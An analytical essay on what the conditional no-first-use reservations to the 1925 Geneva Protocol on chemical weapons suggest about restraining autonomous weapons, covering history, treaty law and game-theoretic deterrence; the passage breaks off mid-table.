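# What conditional no-first-use commitments on chemical weapons teach about restraining autonomous weapons

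## What is being compared

Chemical weapons, then commonly called gas, were among the most destructive new weapons of the First World War. Between the wars, many states joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but they reserved the right to answer a gas attack with gas. Such a promise is called a conditional no-first-use commitment. In the Second World War, the great powers held large stocks of gas but did not use it against each other in battle. Whether similar promises could restrain autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, depends partly on how much of the wartime restraint came from these promises rather than from other causes.

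The first successful gas attack of the First World War took place near the Belgian town of Ypres on 22 April 1915, when German soldiers opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the cloud over the opposing trenches (Faith 2016, *Gas Warfare*). French and German troops had already tried tear gas, with little effect. Britain replied with chlorine at Loos that September, and gas soon became a routine weapon on all sides. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count 21 toxic agents and 66 million gas shells by the end of the war, and estimate that gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead. Mattox (2020), in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, gives roughly 1.29 million gas casualties, of whom about 93 percent survived. These totals are uncertain. Faith finds dependable data for only four countries (France, Germany,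 the United Kingdom and the United States), which together had 496,000 casualties, so more than half of Mattox's total rests on rough estimates.

Few people in 1939 could have been confident that the next war would be fought without gas. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, according to Scharre and Lamberth. On 9 September, days after Britain entered the war, the Swiss Legation passed on Germany's assurance that it would not use gas. This did little to reassure Marcus Samuel, a member of the British Parliament, who asked whether the right thing to do was to order more gas masks, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1939).

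The restraint that followed had limits. Japan used gas against China, which had no chemical weapons. A few isolated gas incidents in Poland may have been accidental or unauthorised. Germany murdered people with gas in its extermination camps. The restraint to be explained is therefore fairly narrow. Powers that could gas each other's armies and cities did not do so, though they bombed those cities with explosives and fire.

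A treaty alone cannot be the answer, because an earlier one broke down within the first year of the First World War. In the Hague declaration of 1899, most of the major powers had agreed not to use projectiles whose object was to spread asphyxiating gas. That promise was also conditional, though in a different way. Mattox points out that it bound the parties only in wars among themselves, and lapsed once a state outside the agreement joined the fighting.

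Scharre and Lamberth think the main difference was knowledge. In 1915 nobody knew what gas could do, and generals were desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches. By 1939 generals knew that gas would probably not win the war and that using it would bring retaliation in kind. In their view, the Geneva Protocol helped as a focal point (a limit so simple that adversaries can settle on it without negotiating) but was not decisive.

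This explanation has much to support it, but it is not conclusive. Scharre and Lamberth themselves observe that the mere threat of gas makes enemy troops fight in masks, which slows them down and worsens their aim, and that Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded. Gas therefore still had some military value. Supply also mattered. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, notes that many of the latest agents were not available in deliverable form when the war began, and that Germany's early conventional victories and growing shortage of raw materials made gas a lower priority. These explanations are compatible, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

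### Four ways of holding back

A conditional no-first-use commitment is a promise not to use a weapon unless an enemy, or an enemy's ally, uses it first. The state that makes it can still produce the weapon and train with it. The Geneva Protocol allowed this because it banned use but not possession. Zanders, in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), reads the treaty as a contract in which the parties made their promises to each other, so if one party broke its promise, the others were no longer bound by theirs towards it. Many governments made this explicit in reservations, which are statements a state makes when joining a treaty to limit what it accepts.

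An unconditional ban on use binds a state even after an enemy has broken it. A state attacked with gas may fight back with its lawful weapons, but not with gas. The Geneva Protocol has moved closer to such a ban over the past century, as most of the states with reservations have withdrawn them.

A ban on possession goes further and takes away the means of retaliating in kind. The standard example is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which prohibits acquiring, holding and using chemical weapons, requires states to destroy their stocks under international supervision, and has an organisation to monitor the chemical industry (Zanders, 2019, *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*). These checks exist because, if a state destroys its stocks and its neighbour secretly keeps some, the first state has lost the deterrent that a conditional promise would have let it keep.

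Finally, states can hold back without promising anything. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of the neutron bomb, which the United States and the Soviet Union both declined to pursue though they had no formal agreement. A tacit understanding takes little time or effort to reach, and it can form between governments that don't talk to each other. But each side has to guess where the other thinks the limit lies.

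In practice these arrangements overlap, which makes it hard to learn from the gas case. Two enemies that have promised not to use gas first will behave, as long as the promise holds, just like two enemies that have promised nothing but fear each other's stocks. The United States did not use gas in the Second World War, even though it did not ratify the Protocol until 1975. Non-use by itself is therefore weak evidence that the promises worked. Better evidence must come from what governments said and planned in private, and from wars in which either the promise or the fear of the enemy's stocks was missing.

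Nuclear no-first-use pledges, such as the one China has made since 1964, are the best-known modern counterparts to the commitments on chemical weapons, but nuclear weapons are far more destructive.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, and a number of states use essentially this definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains how such a weapon works. After a person switches it on, its sensors take in signals such as heat, shape, movement or radar. The weapon compares these with a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, such as the infrared signature of a certain kind of military vehicle,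 and strikes when something matches. The person who switched it on chose the profile, and perhaps the area and the time, but did not choose the particular target and may not know which one it will be.

This definition is wider than the popular picture of a killer robot because the weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence, or even a computer. A landmine qualifies because the victim's weight sets it off. The definition is also narrower, since autonomy in other functions does not count. A drone is not an autonomous weapon just because it flies itself to a location, and neither is a missile that homes in on a target a person has already chosen. Software that recommends targets to a human commander also falls outside the definition, however heavily the commander relies on it.

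The table places the same imaginary drone, armed and looking for tanks, at four points on a scale of human involvement. The last column applies the ICRC's definition.

| Human involvement | What happens when the drone meets a tank | Autonomous weapon system? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | An operator spots the tank on a video feed, aims and fires | No |
| Human approval of each target | Software spots the tank and proposes an attack, then waits for an operator to approve it | No |
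| Human supervision with a veto | Software spots the tank and attacks unless an operator cancels in time | Yes |
| No human decision about the target | Software spots the tank and attacks, and no operator reviews the choice | Yes |

The bottom row is fully autonomous targeting, in which the weapon selects and attacks a target without a person deciding whether to attack that particular target at that time and place. A person still decides to launch the drone, and the ICRC insists that this person remains accountable for the lawfulness of its attacks.

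The distinction between the bottom two rows matters a great deal for policy because, the ICRC reports, almost all of today's autonomous weapons except mines are supervised in real time by a human operator who can intervene. A promise covering every autonomous weapon would restrict the defensive guns that warships use against incoming missiles, while one covering only fully autonomous targeting would leave most of those guns unrestricted.

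The distinctions between the rows are less clear in practice. An operator who has two seconds to cancel an attack, or who is watching thirty drones at once, has a veto but little real chance to use it. Approval can also become a formality if the operator says yes to everything the software proposes. Any commitment that relies on these distinctions will have to specify how much time and information a person needs to make a real decision.

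### Why the comparison is tempting

Governments often want to have a dangerous weapon themselves and to keep their enemies from using it. Scharre and Lamberth treat the balance between these wishes as central to whether states want arms control. A conditional commitment partly satisfies both. A state could sign the Geneva Protocol, keep stockpiling gas, and truthfully tell its public and its generals that it had given up only the right to use gas first.

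Autonomous weapons put governments in a similar position. A drone that picks its own targets can keep working when an enemy jams the radio link that a remotely controlled drone depends on. Few military planners will want to give up that advantage while a rival might be developing the same capability. But there are also good reasons to fear a war in which both sides use such weapons, including harm to civilians and escalation that nobody chose. The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict or explain, and strictly limits the rest. A government that distrusts its rivals may refuse such a treaty but still be willing to pledge not to use autonomous weapons first. If a rival broke its own pledge, the government would lose the advantage of surprise but would still have its weapons.

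Whether the arrangement would hold in a war depends on the answers to three questions. These correspond roughly to conditions that Scharre and Lamberth draw from the wider history of arms control, and the history of gas warfare illustrates each of them.

A promise not to use a weapon first depends on each side being able to tell whether the other has used it. At Ypres this was easy, because a grey-green cloud drifted across the fields and left thousands of French soldiers choking or dead. But suspicion can do damage before there is much evidence. American newspapers had wrongly reported that a French artillery shell released poison gas, and Scharre and Lamberth think the reports may have helped push Germany to develop gas of its own. With autonomous weapons, even an attack may not reveal a breach, since a tank destroyed by a drone may look much the same whichever row of the table the drone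 belonged to. One side could therefore hide a breach, or wrongly conclude that the other had broken the commitment.

Retaliation in kind deters only if the violator would end up worse off than if nobody had used the weapon. This was plausibly true between Britain and Germany, because both could expect gas to cause great suffering and bring no clear advantage. Where the victim could not retaliate in kind, as in China, there was no such threat and no restraint. It is much less obvious that a state would fear autonomous weapons in the same way. If it believed its own were better, it might expect to gain from a war in which both sides used them, and the threat of retaliation in kind would not deter it.

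Autonomous targeting is harder to define than poison gas, although the first rules on gas also left a gap. The 1899 declaration covered projectiles, so when France and Britain protested after Ypres, Germany replied that it had released its chlorine from cylinders and had broken no rule. The wording supported that defense, although Germany had also fired gas shells earlier in the war, to no effect. The 1925 Geneva Protocol closed the gap by banning the use of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", whatever the means of delivery. This gave soldiers and governments a rule that was easy to remember, "no gas". Scharre and Lamberth doubt that artificial intelligence allows such a simple rule, because people disagree about what counts as "AI". Autonomous targeting is a narrower idea and a better candidate, but it describes how a weapon works in a given attack, and one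 drone may be able to switch between all four rows of the table. Landmines have also long killed people without a human selecting each target, so a promise not to be the first to use fully autonomous targeting would have to exclude mines, or existing practice would already violate it.

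## How the 1925 reservations worked in law

In May 1925, as Zanders recounts, 44 delegations met in Geneva under the League of Nations to write a treaty on the arms trade. Theodore Burton, who led the American delegation, proposed that the treaty also ban the export of poison gas. Six weeks later, the delegates signed the Geneva Protocol, a separate document of barely a page that banned the use of gas in war but did not restrict its export.

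The export ban had met two objections. Countries without a chemical industry pointed out that they would be unable to buy what their neighbours could make. The chemists the League had consulted did not think anyone could separate war gases from ordinary chemicals. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) reproduces some of their testimony. André Mayer of the Collège de France saw very little difference between making medicines and making the substances used in war. Joaquin Zanetti of Columbia University thought factories could switch to war production "almost overnight", so any country with a strong chemical industry would frighten its neighbours. Alberto de Marinis, the Italian general who reported for the conference's military committee, concluded that a trade ban was mostly impracticable and would do nothing about the biggest producers. He thought every country should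 instead promise not to use gas.

Military experts had already given up on controlling the production of chemical weapons, at the League of Nations in 1920 and at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. In Washington they proposed banning gas attacks only on cities and other large groups of civilians, which would have left armies free to use gas on each other. The American delegation rejected this, and Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, drafted a complete ban on use. The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed it as one article of a treaty that also dealt with submarines. The treaty never entered into force because France objected to the submarine rules.

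The Geneva conference stalled in 1925. Its lawyers could not agree whether international law already prohibited gas, and several delegations wanted to leave the matter to a later conference. On 5 June Burton suggested reusing Root's article from the Washington text. Poland's delegate, Kazimierz Sosnkowski, insisted on adding bacteriological weapons, and the delegates signed on 17 June. The Protocol kept Root's phrase "between themselves", which he had written three years earlier for five naval powers. The phrase bound signatories only toward each other, and it later made the Protocol conditional.

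### What "bound as between themselves" means

In the Protocol's main sentence, the parties accept the ban on gas, extend it to bacteriological warfare and "agree to be bound as between themselves". The closing paragraph likewise binds each state only towards states that have already confirmed their signatures by depositing formal ratification documents with France, the treaty's depositary.

Zanders reads the Protocol as a contract because of this wording. Britain made its promise only to the other parties, such as Germany and France, and each of them made the same promise to Britain. A state outside the treaty was neither bound by the promise nor protected by it. The same was true of colonies and rebel movements, which could not join. Spain signed the Protocol while its forces were using gas against Berber rebels in Morocco, and even ratification would not have required it to stop.

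This structure had one clear advantage over the Hague declaration of 1899, which lapsed once a non-party joined the fighting. Under the Protocol, the parties stayed bound to each other even then. The promises between Britain and Germany therefore stayed in force when Japan and the United States, which were not parties, entered the Second World War.

Lawyers have disagreed more about what happens when a party breaks its promise. Zanders thinks the contractual wording is enough to let a party retaliate in kind. Kalshoven (1971), a Dutch authority on reprisals, also regarded reciprocity as characteristic of the Protocol, but in a letter to the American lawyer Richard Baxter he connected this with the reservations that states had attached. The difference matters for a party such as Germany, which joined without a reservation. If the wording is enough, Germany could answer gas with gas as freely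 as Britain could. If the right comes from reservations, Germany could do so only against an enemy that had made one, such as Britain, because a state that limits its own promise normally cannot hold the other side to a fuller one.

Between two parties without reservations, such as Germany and Switzerland, neither had a reservation that the other could invoke. On the narrower view, a reply in kind would have needed a separate justification as a belligerent reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act of war meant to make an enemy stop its own violations. In the 1928 Naulilaa arbitration, which concerned a German raid on Portuguese Angola, the arbitrators held that a reprisal must follow an unlawful act and an unsuccessful demand for redress, and must not be wholly out of proportion to the injury. A state released by its own reservation did not face these limits under the Protocol, because its reply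 did not break its promise.

### The reservations, clause by clause

France ratified the Protocol in May 1926, before any other great power. According to a treaty summary hosted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, France declared that the Protocol bound it only towards other parties, and would not bind it towards any enemy whose armed forces or allies did not observe it. The Soviet Union joined on similar terms in 1928. *Gas in Warfare* (1928), a short cable from Moscow in the Otago Daily Times, described the Soviet reservation as freedom "to retaliate against those violating" the Protocol. Britain followed in 1930, and a government answer in Hansard (1955) gives the text of its reservation.

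Britain's first clause limited its promise to states that had ratified the Protocol or acceded to it (joined later without having signed). The Protocol's closing paragraph has much the same effect, so the clause mainly removed doubt. It also meant that a state could gain protection very late. Ethiopia joined on 18 September 1935, about two weeks before Italy invaded, and Italy's promise covered it from then on.

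The second clause released Britain from its obligations towards any enemy whose armed forces did not respect the Protocol's prohibitions. The victim did not have to be British. If Germany had gassed Soviet troops in 1942, Britain could have used gas against Germany without breaking the Protocol, and Churchill publicly threatened that May to respond in this way. The release applied only to the offending enemy, so Britain would still have been bound towards any other party to the Protocol that was fighting it and had kept the rules.

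The same clause covered gas used by an enemy's allies. Presumably the aim was to stop a state from letting a junior partner use gas while keeping its own protection. But the clause also made a state's protection depend on armies it did not command, and it did not define an ally. A formal treaty partner counts, but it is less clear whether two states are allies merely because they are fighting the same enemy.

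The reservations did not address most of what would matter in a crisis. They did not designate anyone to judge whether the enemy had used gas, and the Protocol set up no body to investigate alleged attacks, so each government would have to decide for itself in the middle of a war.

The reservations also set no standard of proof. At the 1925 conference, the Turkish delegate, Mehmed Tevfik, had claimed a right to reply in kind only once the enemy's use of gas was "definitely established", according to Arms Control Law. The British reservation has no such condition, and it does not distinguish between a campaign ordered by a government and a single shell fired by mistake. On a literal reading, even the isolated incidents in Poland in 1939 might have triggered a clause of this kind.

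It was unclear which gases the Protocol covered. The Foreign Office's official print (1930) gives the English and French texts, which have equal authority. The English covers "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", while the French has "similaires", meaning "similar", instead of "other". Tear gas clearly fits the English wording, but one can argue that the French excludes it. In 1930 Britain took the position that the Protocol covered tear gas. If that was right, an enemy who threw tear gas grenades on the battlefield might have released Britain to reply with mustard gas.

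Britain's reservation also set no limit on the size of its reply to a gas attack. Britain would "cease to be bound" towards the offender, so under the Protocol, a gas attack on a single trench could have freed Britain to gas a city.

Britain's reservation did not explain how its promise not to use gas might come back into force after an enemy broke the rules. Suppose that an enemy used gas for a week, then apologised and stopped. The reservation's wording would allow Britain to argue that it was released for the rest of the war, and the enemy to argue that the release ended with the violation. The law of reprisals would favour the enemy, because a reprisal is meant to end a violation and is no longer justified once the violation has stopped.

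### Who owed what to whom in 1942

The table shows the positions of eight powers. The dates when the six wartime parties joined come from Hansard, and other treaty lists sometimes differ by a few days. China here means the Nationalist government. The People's Republic made its own declaration in 1952, with a reservation.

| Power | Date of joining | Reservation in force in 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 9 May 1926 | Bound only towards parties; released if an enemy or its ally breaks the rule |
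| Italy | 3 April 1928 | None recorded |
| Soviet Union | 5 April 1928 | Same two conditions as France |
| Germany | 25 April 1929 | None |
| China | 7 August 1929 | None recorded |
| Britain | 9 April 1930 | Same two conditions as France |
| Japan | Signed in 1925, joined in 1970 | Not a party |
| United States | Signed in 1925, joined in 1975 | Not a party |

The Protocol binds each state only once that state deposits its ratification. Two of the great powers, Japan and the United States, had signed but not ratified it, so they were not parties during the Second World War.

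In 1942 Britain, the Soviet Union, China and the United States were at war with Germany, Italy and Japan, except that the Soviet Union and Japan were at peace with each other until 1945. That made eleven pairs of enemies, and in six of them both sides were parties to the Protocol. In the other five (Japan against Britain, China and the United States, and the United States against Germany and Italy), the treaty imposed no obligation on either side because at least one was not a party.

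Gas became a regular weapon in only one of those five pairs, Japan's war against China. American and German troops fought for years without it, although neither government had any obligation to the other under the Protocol. This suggests that the treaty promise wasn't the main restraint, but it isn't a clean test because the wars were connected. An American gas attack on Germany could have brought a German reply against Britain, so British leaders had good reason to discourage the Americans from using gas. Promises between some of the belligerents may therefore have helped to restrain the rest.

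By the end of 1941, Britain could also argue that, on the plain wording of its reservation, Japan's use of gas in China had released Britain from its promise not to use gas against Germany. Britain owed Germany that promise because Germany was a party. But Germany was also at war with Britain, and had been allied with Japan since the Tripartite Pact of September 1940. Nothing in the clause requires an ally to use gas against British troops or in a way that helps the German war effort.

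One of Germany's two decent answers would have been that Japan had never joined the Protocol, so it had exchanged no promise with China and could not break a prohibition that did not apply to it. But the British clause required only that the ally "do not respect" the prohibitions, and a state can fail to respect a rule it never accepted. *Chemical Warfare*, a 1929 newspaper report from Geneva, described the reservation more loosely, as applying to enemies or allies that did not "accept" the Protocol. That wording was probably just careless, but under it Japan's absence from the treaty might have released Britain even if Japan had used no gas.

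Germany's other answer is that if the clause was meant to stop an enemy from profiting from its ally's use of gas, it should not apply to a separate war in Asia from which Germany gained little. An impartial court might have accepted this argument, but the reservation left the decision to Britain.

Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 gave Britain a second possible ground. This was a much clearer breach than Japan's, because Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the Protocol at the time. But the gas attacks had ended before Italy and Germany signed their military alliance in 1939. The reservation did not settle whether a lapsed promise could revive, so it was unclear whether such an old violation still counted.

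Britain did not use gas against Germany on either ground, even though events had arguably met its conditions for release by 1942. The remaining legal obligation therefore cannot fully explain its restraint. The vague wording may even have made restraint easier. Although it would have let a government retaliate on thin evidence, it also let one that preferred to avoid a gas war decide that a distant breach did not count.

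### How the conditions fell away

The United States proposed and signed the ban but took half a century to ratify it. According to the NTI-hosted summary, the treaty first failed because lobbying by the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry kept it from a vote in the full Senate. In 1949 the Senate sent it back to President Truman along with other neglected treaties.

By 1943 the American government, which had not joined the treaty, believed that the ban on first use had become customary international law. Such law arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law, and it binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty. In 1925, by contrast, the conference's lawyers could not agree that gas was illegal at all. If the ban on first use is customary, a reservation limiting it to parties loses most of its effect, because non-parties are protected too.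 The right to reply in kind is not affected in the same way, since a reply is not a first use.

President Nixon revived the effort to ratify the Protocol in November 1969. Baxter and Buergenthal's *Legal Aspects of the Geneva Protocol of 1925* describes how he reaffirmed that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons and extended this pledge to incapacitating ones. He also gave up biological weapons entirely. But American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and long-standing uncertainty about what the Protocol covered delayed ratification for five years. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, for a resolution treating the use of any chemical agent in war as illegal. Britain, which had counted tear gas as prohibited in 1930, decided in 1970 that the newer agent CS was harmless enough to be exempt.

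The Senate Foreign Relations Committee refused to endorse the administration's narrower reading of the treaty. In 1974 the committee agreed not to contest it, and in return the Ford administration renounced the first use of riot control agents and herbicides as national policy, with exceptions such as rescuing downed pilots and controlling rioting prisoners of war. The Senate approved the Protocol unanimously, and the United States became a party on 10 April 1975.

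The United States made a narrower reservation than Britain and France. It kept the right to answer chemical weapons with chemical weapons, but not biological weapons with biological weapons. The Netherlands had made the same distinction in 1930.

The Chemical Weapons Convention ended its members' remaining right to retaliate in kind. Each state undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons. Zanders explains that each state makes this commitment individually, so another state's violation does not end it. The convention also allows no reservations to its articles.

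A member of the convention can no longer use the right it reserved in the 1920s, and many governments have withdrawn their reservations to remove the contradiction. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a page that NTI no longer updates, lists 23 states as still having them, including China, India, Israel, North Korea and the United States. The number is approximate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023) notes that some former colonies inherited reservations without making their own. Not every reservation concerns retaliation, either. Syria's, in the list attached to the NTI-hosted summary, says only that joining the treaty does not amount to recognising Israel.

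The remaining reservations matter less than their number suggests, because 21 of the 23 states that still have them also belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The exceptions are Israel, which signed the convention but did not ratify it, and North Korea, which never signed. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024), a resolution asking states to withdraw their remaining reservations. The vote was 181 to none, with two abstentions. Israel and the United States were the two states that abstained when a committee voted on the same text earlier that session, according to the United Nations.

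### Why humanitarian law mostly rejects reciprocity

Humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, has moved away more generally from promises that work like contracts. One reason is that retaliation usually harms the wrong people. When a government orders a gas attack and the enemy replies in kind, the victims are soldiers and civilians who had no say in the decision. Each side also judges its own case, so a mistaken accusation can start a cycle in which both sides believe they are retaliating. Finally, a rule that protects people only while the enemy obeys it tends to fail when they most need protection.

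States applied this reasoning to prisoners first. A 1929 convention banned reprisals against prisoners of war, and the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 extended the protection to groups such as the wounded and civilians under occupation. Parties must respect these conventions "in all circumstances". Under the fourth convention, as SIPRI notes, a state that withdraws during a war remains bound until peace has been concluded and it has met its obligations.

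The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties turned the idea into a general rule. If one party commits a serious breach of a treaty among many states, a party specially affected by the breach may normally suspend the treaty in its dealings with the violator. Article 60(5) exempts provisions that protect "the human person" in humanitarian treaties. If a state tortures its prisoners, its enemy must still treat prisoners humanely.

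It is less certain that this exception would have overridden the gas reservations. The Vienna Convention does not apply to treaties concluded before it came into force, and Article 60(4) preserves any special arrangement a treaty makes for a breach. A government could argue that its reservation was such an arrangement, and that the Protocol regulates a weapon, whereas Article 60(5) was written for rules on the treatment of people. An opponent could reply that a ban on poison gas plainly protects people, including soldiers.

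Additional Protocol I of 1977, which updated the Geneva Conventions, went further by banning reprisals against civilians in general. It had 174 parties at the start of 2023, though the United States had signed without ratifying. But the protocol does not forbid every reprisal against enemy soldiers. Where a reprisal is still lawful, the usual conditions are that it must be a last resort, follow a warning, be proportionate, have approval from the highest level of government and end when the enemy's violations end. These conditions cover several points that the 1925 reservations left open. For chemical weapons, though, the Chemical Weapons Convention's unconditional promise closed the remaining gap.

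Some governments still want to be released from a rule if an enemy breaks it. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that it might take otherwise prohibited measures against an enemy that made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, but only to make the attacks stop, and only after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. The case for tolerating such a condition is that without it a government may refuse to join a treaty, or may leave during a crisis when it finds its enemy ignoring the rules. The United States insisted on a right of chemical retaliation until May 1991, late in the negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention includes no such right, but a member may withdraw with 90 days' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

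The history of the Protocol gives only modest support to the argument that allowing reservations brings more states into a treaty. France, Britain and the Soviet Union all insisted on conditions and plausibly would not have joined without them. But Germany and Italy joined without conditions, and the US Senate did not approve the Protocol in the 1920s even though it could have attached a reservation. Germany may have found it easy to join unconditionally because the 1919 peace treaty had already forbidden it to possess gas, so on paper it had nothing to retaliate with.

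The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger evidence that states will accept a ban without reservations, since nearly every state has joined it and it allows none. But its members know that rivals in the treaty must destroy their stocks and accept inspections, and a member attacked with chemical weapons can ask the others for help. The parties to the Geneva Protocol had none of these assurances, so a promise that ended when the enemy broke its own was easier to accept. A pledge not to be the first to use fully autonomous targeting, without similar assurances, would put governments in much the same position.

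## The theory of restraint by threat of retaliation in kind

Nobody enforced the Geneva Protocol, so a government tempted to break its promise during a war mainly had to fear that the enemy would use gas in return. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives a simple way to work out when that fear is strong enough to prevent first use.

Suppose two countries at war both have the same weapon. The war runs in periods, which could be weeks or months, and in each period both governments decide whether to use the weapon without knowing what the other will do. A country gets its best payoff for the period, T, if it alone uses the weapon. The next best is R, if neither country uses it, followed by P, if both do. The worst payoff, S, goes to a country that holds back while its enemy uses the weapon.

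Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) labels the payoffs T for temptation, R for reward, P for punishment and S for the "sucker's payoff". If the countries play only once, each does better by using the weapon whatever the other does, because T is higher than R and P is higher than S. Both therefore use it and get P, although they would have got R if neither had used it. Repetition can change this, because a country that uses the weapon today may face retaliation later.

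### When the threat is strong enough

Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next period relative to the present one. If d is 0.9, a payoff one period away counts for 90% as much as the same payoff now, and a payoff two periods away counts for 81%. The weight is below 1 partly because governments care less about the distant future and partly because the war may end before the payoff arrives. Let q be the chance that the enemy detects a violation in the period when it happens.

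Suppose both countries hold back until someone detects a violation, and then use the weapon in every period from then on. Axelrod calls this "permanent retaliation". Suppose also, for now, that nobody detects a violation that did not happen.

A country that breaks the rule once gains T − R immediately. If the enemy detects the violation, the country gets P instead of R in every later period. That costs it R − P each time, with weights of d, d², d³ and so on, which add up to d/(1 − d). The expected loss is therefore q·(R − P)·d/(1 − d). The country has no reason to break the rule if this loss is at least as large as the gain, and multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives the condition for restraint:

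d·q·(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)·(T − R)

It is enough to check whether a single violation benefits a country. A country that gets away with one faces the same choice in the next period, so if one violation doesn't benefit it, a series of them doesn't either.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a paper on working hours and the governance of AI, proves this condition for any number of players, and a computer has checked the proof. Dasdan also shows that if the condition fails, no other arrangement based on the same public signals can sustain unbroken restraint, provided that a punished player can always secure at least P. A milder threat therefore cannot succeed where permanent retaliation fails, though a threat of something worse than mutual use might.

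If detection is certain, q is 1 and the condition becomes d·(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)·(T − R). Collecting the terms that contain d gives d·(T − P) ≥ T − R, or:

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) uses the same threshold on a different scale. It sets T to 1 and P to 0, so the condition is that R and d add up to at least 1.

For example, if R is 3, P is 1 and d is 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 30 points and permanent mutual use is worth 10. If the enemy detects a country's violation, the country loses 2 points in every later period. Those losses are worth 18 points when the country decides whether to violate, so the chance of detection must be at least (T − 3)/18 for restraint to hold.

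| Payoff from using the weapon alone (T) | Immediate gain (T − R) | Lowest detection chance that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.2 | About 1% |
| 5 | 2 | About 11% |
| 9 | 6 | About 33% |
| 21 | 18 | 100% |

The less a country gains by using a weapon first, the less verification is needed to restrain it. If T is 3.2, a country with about a 98% chance of escaping detection would still have no reason to break the commitment, because it would risk 18 points to gain 0.2. If T is above 21, even certain detection would not deter it. Anyone judging a proposed commitment should therefore find out how much a country would gain by breaking it before deciding how good inspections need to be.

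The same arithmetic makes successful restraint hard to interpret. If T is only slightly above R, a weak threat and poor monitoring are enough to prevent use. If T is below R, countries will not use the weapon even without a threat. How much the threat of retaliation helped prevent gas warfare therefore depends on how much governments thought they could gain from gas. Scharre and Lamberth think gas has real military advantages, and that most states have held back because of the suffering it causes and the fear of retaliation in kind.

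This problem also affects the best-known example of reciprocity in war. In the chapter on trench warfare in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod describes quiet stretches of the Western Front where each side avoided shooting to kill as long as the other did the same. German snipers fired at cottage walls until they had cut a hole, which showed the British what they could do if provoked. Axelrod treats this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A post on Good Authority, a political science website, disputes that it was one, as the political scientist Joanne Gowa did in a 1986 review of the book. Axelrod's reading depends on the claim that shooting to kill always gave a short-run advantage, since a weakened enemy would be less dangerous in the next big battle. If the soldiers gained little by it, shooting at an enemy who held his fire was no better for them than mutual restraint,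 and the quiet needed no threat to sustain it.

### False alarms

Suppose that in each period of mutual restraint there is a 2% chance that one side wrongly concludes that the other has used the weapon. The chance of getting through 50 periods without such a mistake is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 0.36. If retaliation is permanent, restraint would probably collapse before the end of a 50-period war, even though neither country had broken its promise.

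False alarms also weaken deterrence before any of them happens. A country that expects restraint to break down anyway has less to lose by breaking it. If f is the chance of an alarm when both countries have held back, and q is the chance of an alarm when one of them has not, the condition becomes:

d·(q − f)·(R − P) ≥ (1 − d + d·f)·(T − R)

With f at 2% and the other numbers unchanged, q has to be about 15% instead of 11% when T is 5, and about 41% instead of 33% when T is 9. Deterrence depends on the difference between q and f. If alarms are as common without a violation as with one, a violation adds nothing to the risk, and the threat is useless however often governments carry it out.

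A government can't avoid the problem by ignoring alarms it believes to be false. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, explain why, using the example of a cartel whose firms have agreed to keep output low and prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and a low price can mean either that someone has cheated or that demand is weak. The firms therefore agree to start a price war, producing more for a fixed time, whenever the price drops below a certain level. In the resulting equilibrium nobody ever cheats, and every firm knows this, but price wars still break out when demand is weak. The firms have to go through with them because cheating would become safe if they ignored low prices.

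Applied to weapons, this result means that a government might have to use gas against an enemy it believed to be innocent, because its threat would otherwise no longer deter. Probably few governments would think this way in a real crisis, and the reservations to the Geneva Protocol did not require them to. But a government that always gives its enemy the benefit of the doubt makes violations less risky for that enemy.

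The firms in the cartel also all see the same price, an advantage that enemies at war usually lack. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) makes the more general point that when everyone observes the same signal, they can agree on when punishment starts and stops, even if the signal is sometimes wrong. Two armies have separate and mostly secret evidence. If one retaliates for an attack that the other knows nothing about, the other will see the retaliation as the first use.

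### Forgiving and proportionate replies

The price wars in Green and Porter's model end after a set time, and the firms then go back to cooperating. Countries could do the same. If every alarm led to five periods of mutual use followed by renewed restraint, false alarms at a rate of 2% would cause mutual use in about 9% of all periods, instead of ending restraint for good.

But a shorter punishment also deters less. The next table gives the lowest chance of detection that sustains restraint, using the same payoffs as before and again assuming no false alarms.

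| Length of retaliation | T = 3.2 | T = 5 | T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 11% | Impossible | Impossible |
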